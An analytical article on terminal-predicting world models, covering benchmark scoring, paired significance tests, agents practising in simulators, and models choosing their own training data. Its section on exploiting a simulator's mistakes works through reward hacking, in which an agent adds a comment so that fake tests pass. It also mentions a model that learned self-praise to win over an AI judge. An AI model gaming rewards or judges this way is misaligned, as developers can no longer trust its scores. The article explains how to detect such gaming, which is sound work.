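With standard instructions, DeepSeek leads Sol by 10.9 points on format. Format counts for a fifth of the total, so this adds 2.2 points to the average, or about 45% of DeepSeek's lead. The lead on factuality adds only 0.6. Running Sol in the agent harness raises its format score by nearly ten points but doesn't change its score for consistency with the rest of the session. Sol's first score apparently understated its knowledge of terminals because it lost points for how it wrote out the screen.

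A specialist trained on raw terminal logs sees thousands of correctly formatted screens, so it should do well on format. If its format mark were 86 and its other four marks equalled Sol's, it would beat Sol by four points without being any better at working out what a command does. Layout matters because an exact prediction has to include it, but an agent reading the screen can usually cope with a misplaced blank line but not with a wrong file name.

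The original benchmark's judge, GPT-5.2, is an OpenAI model and could conceivably favour Sol because the two models have similar habits. Any such bias was too weak to put Sol ahead of DeepSeek under standard instructions. The more likely problem is self-praise of the kind the Qwen team's model learned to add during training. If Li's team trained its model against an AI judge, testing it with a different judge or programmed checks would be safer. Publishing the marks for each dimension would help either way.

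### Performance outside terminals

Sol seems unusually weak in terminals when given standard instructions. Prompted that way, it trails DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash there but beats it in the other three AgentWorldBench domains that *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tested: software engineering (65.9 to 63.5), Android phones (62.8 to 57.3) and web browsing (54.2 to 52.5). A model could therefore beat Sol in terminals and still lose to it almost everywhere else.

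The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model's published scores are higher than Sol's for terminals and software engineering, but lower for web browsing (51.0 against 54.2). Training did not improve its score on MCP tools, which was 68.3 before and 68.2 afterwards.

It is unclear how Li's model performs outside terminals. Testing it elsewhere would show whether terminal training had damaged its other abilities, as heavy training on one subject often does, and would help explain the win. If the model improved on phones and browsers it had never explored, it probably learned something general about predicting how an environment responds, or at least about presenting an answer. If it improved only in terminals, it more likely learned facts about commands and files. The base model would need the same tests, because a high score in another domain might predate the terminal training.

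### Is the lead larger than chance?

Even a fair test has a limited number of questions, and a different selection might have produced a different winner. The size of Li's lead is unknown, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions with right-or-wrong answers, and Li's model gets 62% right and Sol 59%.

If each model had answered its own separate sample of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

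SE = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 500) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 percentage points. The gap of 3 points is about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so the result would be very weak evidence.

But both models answered the same questions, and many of those questions were easy or hard for both. Only the questions where the models disagree carry information about which is better:

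| | Sol right | Sol wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Li's model right | 270 | 40 |
| Li's model wrong | 25 | 165 |

Li's model gets 310 right in total and Sol 295, exactly as before. The models disagree on 65 questions, which split 40 to 25. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about √65, or 8.1. The paired result is therefore

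*z* = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) ≈ 1.9

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. That is fairly good evidence, though it falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. If the models had instead disagreed on 185 questions, split 100 to 85, the scores would be the same, but the three-point gap would be only 1.1 standard errors. A report that gives only "62% against 59%" therefore leaves out how often the models disagreed, which affects the strength of the evidence.

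Questions from the same session complicate this, because a model that misunderstands a folder early on may get several related questions wrong, and those errors are not independent. The 354 terminal questions in the original benchmark come from only 76 sessions, according to *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, about half as many as the Qwen team's sampling rule implies. The researchers accounted for this by drawing whole sessions at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gap. They did this 10,000 times to see how much the gap varied.

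In their terminal comparisons between the standard Sol and Sol with a harness, this made the margins of error roughly a tenth wider than treating every question as independent would. A similar adjustment would reduce the 1.9 standard errors in the example to about 1.7. Their results also suggest that, for scores from an AI judge, a lead of less than about 2.5 points on those 354 questions would be hard to tell from chance. The threshold is probably higher for two unrelated models, which disagree more often than two versions of Sol.

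These calculations don't account for luck in training. If Li's team had trained ten equally good versions and picked the one with the highest test score, that version's score would typically be about 1.5 standard errors above its true level, provided the versions' errors were independent. Choosing the version on a separate set of questions would avoid this bias. To support the claim about self-chosen experience, the team would also need to repeat the training several times with each source of data, since two runs on the same data can produce different scores.

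### Opponents that were missing

IBTimes UK reports a comparison only with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with newer models such as GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would be a more useful opponent than another flagship. It had already beaten GPT-5.6 Sol by nearly five points on the original terminal questions with standard instructions, so a model that beats GPT-5.6 Sol by less than that might not beat DeepSeek.

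## Using a terminal predictor to train agents and improve models

A real terminal prints the result of a command almost at once and is always right, so developers rarely need a model just to predict that result. A terminal predictor is more useful for training agents. An agent can practise on the predictor instead of a real terminal. Developers can also train a model to predict terminal output first and then use it as an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested both uses of a language world model. It is unclear whether Induction Labs has tried either with Li's model.

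### Practising in a simulated environment

Practice in a simulated terminal begins with a written description of a machine and a task. The agent types a command, the world model writes the output, and both models add the exchange to their histories. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, a judge scores the session, and the score becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. No command runs, and the files exist only as text in the world model's history, so a file effectively vanishes if the world model loses track of it.

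The Qwen team's reasons for using a simulator are scale and control. A simulator can imitate systems that developers can't copy, such as a company's private software, and systems where a mistake would be permanent. The team doesn't present it as a way to save money, and for terminals it would probably be a poor one, because an isolated Linux machine is cheap to run, while a large model has to generate every line of simulated output.

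The simulator can also produce unusual conditions on request. One of the team's instructions describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs the PyTorch library, the download must finish normally, the unpacking must fail because the disk is full, and a later check of disk space must be consistent with that failure. The simulator needs only a paragraph of instructions to do this, while getting a real machine to fail at exactly that point takes some work.

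The team's first experiment simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for everyday work such as scheduling, email, coding and managing files. The world model had never trained on OpenClaw. The team extracted the starting state and the user's request from each of a small number of real sessions, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. The agent, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, practised for up to 50 turns per session.

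The second experiment covered tools connected through MCP. Here the team also tried *control instructions*, which told the simulator to return occasional errors, split long results over several pages or let part of a batch fail.

| Test | Simulator used for practice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Claw-Eval | Qwen-AgentWorld, larger | 65.4 | 69.7 |
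| QwenClawBench | Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.9 | 47.8 |
| QwenClawBench | Qwen-AgentWorld, larger | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon | Qwen-AgentWorld, no control instructions | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Tool Decathlon | Qwen-AgentWorld, with control instructions | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | Qwen-AgentWorld, no control instructions | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| MCPMark | Qwen-AgentWorld, with control instructions | 21.5 | 33.8 |

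The quality of the simulator made a large difference. Qwen3.6-Plus, which barely helped, scores 50.8 for prediction across the seven domains of AgentWorldBench, while the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, which clearly helped, scores 58.7. Two simulators are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a lead in prediction like the one Li's model has over Sol could matter for training agents.

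Without control instructions, the MCP practice did little or nothing. The Qwen team attributes this to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. With the instructions, the agent's success on MCPMark's file-system tasks rose from 16.7% to 30.0%, but its scores on GitHub and browser-control tasks didn't change.

The team reports no terminal benchmark results from simulated practice. File-system tasks are fairly close to terminal work, but a simulated terminal must also handle running programs, permissions and long chains of commands.

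### When simulated practice beat the real environment

The team compared simulated and real practice on web search. They created 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented but consistent facts, and the world model acted as the search engine. A world might specify that 430 people have moved to Mars by 2030, and the world model would write matching news articles and population records. An agent can't answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to later confuse what it read in training with real facts.

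The test, WideSearch, has 200 tasks in which an agent collects facts from the real web and arranges them in a table. An agent with 35 billion parameters scored 34.0 before training and 50.3 after training in the fictional worlds. The same agent trained with a live search engine instead scored 45.6. The comparison covers the first 60 training steps, so it doesn't show which method would do better in a longer run. A much larger agent, which started at 70.1, gained only 3.9 points from training in the fictional worlds.

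The number of pages the agents opened probably explains much of the difference. The team had set up the simulator to return search results that hinted at an answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the pages. It went from opening 2.5 pages per session to 4.0. With the live engine, where the short summaries often contained enough information, the number fell to 1.5. Opening more pages helps on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables.

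The advantage therefore came at least partly from a well-designed exercise, and a live search engine with shortened summaries might have taught the same habit. This makes it hard to predict whether simulation would have the same advantage in terminals. Developers can already fill a real disk, remove a package or cut off the network, and the machine will respond correctly every time. To improve on that, a simulated terminal would probably have to offer access to systems that nobody can copy.

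### How an agent exploits a simulator's mistakes

*WorldTUI* (Edwardsson, 2026) describes a small terminal simulator that runs in a web browser. A language model with 360 million parameters, trained on sessions from real programs, predicts how each keypress changes the screen. It can create files and run a text editor, and it usually remembers what the user wrote a few commands earlier. But Edwardsson suggests typing `pythoon` to see that there is no real shell behind it, since a real shell would normally reply that no such command exists.

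If a simulator starts Python in response to `pythoon`, a visitor may find the flaw amusing, but an agent in training would learn that the misspelling works. Training wouldn't correct the mistake because the agent isn't penalized for it.

Other mistakes could do more harm. Suppose an agent has to fix a program so its tests pass. The simulator has learned from many sessions in which programmers edited a file and the tests then passed, so it may predict "12 passed" after any plausible edit. An agent that only adds a comment and runs the tests would then get full reward.

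Reinforcement learning will find such a trick even if the agent stumbles on it rarely. Say that the agent attempts an honest repair in 98% of sessions and succeeds in a quarter of them, while it adds a comment in the other 2% and the simulator accepts this nine times out of ten. The average reward is

0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.263

Honest repairs earn 0.25 on average, slightly less than this, so training makes them less likely. The trick earns 0.90 and becomes more likely. The simulator's scores could then develop like this, even if honest repairs also improve from 25% to 45% success along the way:

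| Sessions using the trick | Success in the simulator | Success in a real terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% | 41% | 32% |
| 40% | 63% | 27% |
| 80% | 81% | 9% |

The simulator's score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A single early test in a real terminal wouldn't either, because real success also rises at first. Developers need to test the agent on real machines repeatedly during training and watch the gap between the two columns.

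To find the cause, they can replay the commands from high-scoring simulated sessions on a real machine with the same starting state, and look for the first output that differs. If many sessions diverge after the same kind of command, the agent is probably exploiting a mistake the predictor makes on that command. They can then add the real output to the predictor's training data to correct the mistake.

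Scoring is also less reliable in a simulation because, unlike a real machine, a simulated one has no files for a program to inspect after the agent finishes. For OpenClaw, the Qwen team listed the conditions that should hold at the end of each task and used the list to score the sessions automatically. An agent can learn to satisfy such a list with convincing text, so both the scoring and the simulator need checking.

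The control instructions in the MCP experiment created another risk, because they specified the final state required for success and the simulator could have leaked it to the agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* addresses this risk by testing the agents in real environments on tasks they had not practiced. The gains there show that practice helped overall, although the agents may still have picked up some bad habits.

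Long sessions make all of this harder. If a simulator gets each output right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, a session of *n* commands has no errors with probability *q*ⁿ. About 61% of fifty-command sessions would be free of errors at 99% accuracy, but only 22% at 97%.

As future work, the Qwen team suggests a router that chooses between the world model and the real environment. That seems well suited to web searches, which are mostly independent of each other. In a terminal, the real machine would have to run the first thirty-nine commands before it could return the output of the fortieth, so the simulator would save very little.

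### Learning to predict before learning to act

The other use is to train a model to predict outputs and then run it as an agent, which requires no simulated practice. Developers hope that learning to predict what a command will do helps the model choose better commands.

The Qwen team tested this on an in-house model with 35 billion parameters, which had completed general pretraining and fine-tuning but no world-model training. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting one output at a time. It didn't practise using tools or completing tasks at this stage. The team tested it as an agent immediately afterwards, without any further training:

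| Test | Before | After | Domain included in prediction training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3 | 39.6 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 | Yes |
| WideSearch | 33.4 | 46.2 | Yes |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 | No |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 | No |
| BFCL v4 (calling functions) | 62.3 | 71.3 | No |

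The improvement on Terminal-Bench is between five and six more completed tasks out of 89, averaged over five runs. This is the most relevant result for Li's model because it suggests that learning to predict terminals can make a model better at using them.

One of those tasks, setting up a mailing list, shows how this might work. The mail server kept rejecting messages because the recipient's address wasn't on its list of known recipients. Before the prediction training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, added the address to the list and passed the task.

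The Qwen team chose this example, but also measured the effect more broadly. When the model predicted a result in its written reasoning before acting, it was right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after.

The gains are large, but the experiment lacks an important control, because reinforcement learning on something else, such as mathematics, might also have made the model a better agent. The team's results give some reason to suspect this. The published Qwen3.5 model of the same size, which the team used for the OpenClaw practice, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench without any world-model training. Prediction training brought the in-house model to roughly the level that the company's ordinary training had already reached. Applying prediction training to the published model would show whether it adds anything to ordinary training.

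Other evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found only small and uneven benefits when their agents learned to predict outputs as well as actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that ECHO, a method that adds output prediction to an agent's reinforcement learning, roughly doubled performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0. ECHO may have helped more because its agents learned to predict while they were also learning from success and failure. The Qwen model also had an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' agents because it learned to reason in words before each prediction, and an agent can use the same reasoning to choose a command.

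*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites work by Qian and colleagues in which current agents made poor use of a world model as a tool. The agents could not reliably judge when to run a simulation or what to do with the result. This favours building prediction into the agent's own weights over having it consult a separate world model before each command.

Induction Labs had already followed this order with Photon-1, which learned to predict screens before it learned to issue actions. In a further test on tournament checkers games, Photon-1 predicted the game better than both comparison models and also chose better moves. The company therefore has experience turning a predictor into an agent, and its terminal model would be an obvious candidate for the same approach.

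### Exploring again with the better model

A trained predictor can also improve the next round of exploration by directing any curiosity reward towards commands whose results it can't yet predict well. If the same model explores and predicts, it may get better at reaching difficult states, because it can better predict what its commands will do. The new sessions then train a better predictor for the following round.

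It is unclear whether Li's team ran this loop once or repeatedly. A single round shows only that self-chosen data can improve a model, and it would take several to show whether the improved model finds better data than the original could and how quickly the gains shrink.

*Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (Savov, 2025) describes the single-round version. An agent explored game environments with a reward for making the world model uncertain, and the world model then trained on the agent's sessions. Its image predictions improved by up to 7.4 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match.

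*Dream-RSI* (Guo, 2026) applies the same loop to agents that search for better algorithms and faster code. The record of past attempts becomes a simulator, in which the system tests a new search strategy by replaying what earlier choices led to instead of making new attempts. The system then uses the improved strategy on real problems and adds the results to the simulator. In several settings, this greatly reduced the resources needed for discovery, while the quality of the solutions stayed the same or improved. The loop changes the strategy that directs the coding agent, but not the agent itself. Replay can evaluate only paths already tried, so the system still needs real attempts to learn about new ones.

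The same applies to a terminal loop. As long as a real machine supplies the outputs, each round corrects the predictor's mistakes. If the explorer used the simulated terminal instead to save money, the predictor would be training on its own predictions, and an error about how `tar` behaves could persist through every round. Even with real outputs, a model that trains only on the newest sessions may get worse on older material, so developers usually mix old and new data.

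### PROWL: searching for a world model's failures

The AI company Odyssey built a loop of this kind for video. In its system, PROWL, one model explores Minecraft to find situations that a world model predicts badly, and the world model then trains on them. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROWL* that recordings of people contain too few of the rare events where prediction fails, because the recordings mostly show common and successful behaviour.

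The world model, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, first learned from recordings of people looking for caves. The explorer started from an existing model that plays Minecraft in a human-like way. In each round, the explorer plays the real game while the world model predicts what its actions will produce. The explorer receives a score for each session:

score = *z*(image error) + λ *z*(motion error) + change in image error

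Image error measures the difference between compressed versions of the predicted and real frames. Motion error compares how things move between frames in the prediction and in the real session, which shows whether the world model followed the explorer's actions. The *z* means that each error is measured relative to the other sessions in storage, and λ sets the weight of the motion error. The last term lowers a session's score if the world model has improved on it since the previous check. High-scoring sessions stay at the front of the training queue, and the world model learns from an equal mixture of these and the original human recordings.

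A second formula stops the explorer from drifting into strange behaviour. Training maximises

E[score] − *c* × KL(explorer ‖ human-like player)

where KL measures how much the explorer's choice of actions differs from that of the human-like player it started as, and *c* is the size of the penalty. With *c* at 0.5, the explorer discovered that swinging the camera wildly produced large errors, and late in training it moved the camera about twice as fast as the more constrained explorers. The world model could learn to predict this motion to some extent, but the effort used up capacity and caused visual glitches. Penalties of 1.0 and 1.5 prevented the problem.

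Güzel and colleagues compared PROWL with the most important control for self-chosen data, a second world model given the same amount of additional training in the same game. The control's explorer remained the original human-like player and never learned to seek failures. PROWL did better on unfamiliar tasks, failures found by other explorers, new combinations of actions and longer predictions. This is good evidence that, at least in Minecraft, choosing experience can help beyond the benefit of collecting more of it.

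PROWL also found behaviour that was missing from the human recordings, so the penalty still allowed some new behaviour. Hawke describes a half-turn followed by a dash, which the improved world model rendered correctly while the original broke down mid-turn.

In a terminal, PROWL's score would keep rewarding the explorer for running commands with random output. The penalty wouldn't help much because people often type such commands, so the score itself would have to change.

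PROWL keeps its explorer close to human play and trains half the time on human recordings, whereas Li's model trained without human-supervised data during its exploration stage. Li's explorer therefore has more freedom but less protection against the terminal equivalent of swinging the camera.

### What the experiment automates in AI research

Developing an AI model involves choosing a training method, assembling data, running the training and testing the result. In Li's experiment, the model helps assemble the data by choosing which commands to try, and running them in the terminal produces training examples. People invented the exploration method and presumably also chose the terminal environment, the benchmark and the model to compare against.

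This is a limited form of AI doing AI research, but data is an important part of that research. Skilled people spend a lot of time deciding what a model should learn from, and a model that could do this well would remove a bottleneck. It would need to identify gaps in its own knowledge, which is also a useful skill for a researcher.

GPT-5.6 Sol took over a different part of the process, *post-training*, which follows pretraining and shapes a model's skills and behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported OpenAI's account of how Sol did this for Luna. A researcher gave Sol a short, rather vague prompt, and Sol had to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, start the training and check that it was running properly.

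The achievement was smaller than it first sounded. Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, so Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks, but he still called it "a huge deal".

thezvi reports in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* that Nikola Jurkovic questioned even the reduced version. He asked OpenAI to confirm a narrower reading, in which Sol modified a scheduling file and started a run in a controlled setting, separate from the training of the Luna model that the company released. Two weeks of skilled work is valuable on either reading, but on the narrower one it would be a demonstration rather than a step in building a product.

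Sol did the engineering around a training recipe that people had already worked out. Li's model supplied the training data, and people presumably ran the training. Neither model chose what was worth training for. A system that combined the two abilities could explore, find a weakness, prepare a training run to fix it and start exploring again, which would be much closer to a model improving itself.

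OpenAI also tested its models on research tasks such as debugging training systems, running experiments and improving another model. Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the company's combined index, according to The Decoder. That index measures research work directly, whereas a model could do very well on Li's benchmark without being able to design an experiment.

### Where should new experience come from?

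Researchers disagree about what models should learn from after training on most of the useful text people have written. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and the researcher Khurram Javed call synthetic data a mistake and favour continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from the world for as long as it operates.

There is a good case for this view, because synthetic data can contain only what its generator has learned or happens to make up, while interacting with the world corrects a learner's mistakes, and the world keeps changing. Terminals also change as programs get new versions, options disappear and error messages are reworded, so a predictor that stopped learning in November will slowly become out of date.

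Li's experiment is closer to this view than the phrase "self-generated data" suggests. The model chose the commands, but the outputs it learned from are real observations of a small, artificial world. But IBTimes UK describes the exploration as part of a training stage, and a model that stops learning after that stage is not learning continually. A fair test of Sutton and Javed's position would leave the model running while the software in its environment changed, and check whether it learned the changes without forgetting what it knew.

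Their objection applies more directly to agents that practise inside a predictor. The fictional search worlds in *Qwen-AgentWorld* are a serious counterexample to its strongest form, because everything the agent read while practising was synthetic and it still improved on the real web. One reason may be that an agent can learn skills from a simulator that was never trained on them. For example, a program that contains only the rules of chess can be used to train a strong player, since good play emerges from many games under correct rules. But this argument depends on the rules being correct, and a language model's simulation of a terminal is only approximately correct.

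Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that early language models kept improving as they grew partly because almost every new web page contained something unfamiliar, from a new kind of typing error to new facts. Vedder calls this constant supply a "Novelty Pump" and says it kept the models from simply memorising their data. Much of the web was also junk, such as menus and cookie notices. Removing repeated and useless material reduced one large collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its original size.

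An exploring model could be a new source of novelty. Li's method reportedly increases diversity up to fivefold, which suggests that it supplies more novelty than whatever it was compared with. But terminals also produce junk, such as random bytes and endless new folders, so the data needs to be filtered during exploration or afterwards.

The explorer can also run out of surprises, because one sandbox contains a limited number of programs, and a better explorer will exhaust them sooner. Developers could create new behaviour to predict by installing new software, connecting several machines or letting the explorer write its own programs. Each addition probably requires more human work or weaker limits on the sandbox, unless the explorer can learn to make its own environment more interesting.

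Vedder's proposal also has robots practice in simulation, but in "traditional" simulators, presumably ones that calculate the physics from written rules. For terminals, developers already have something better, because they can run as many copies of the real thing as they can afford. Exploring real terminals therefore seems safer for learning about ordinary Linux machines, and a learned simulator is more attractive for systems that an explorer can't freely experiment on.
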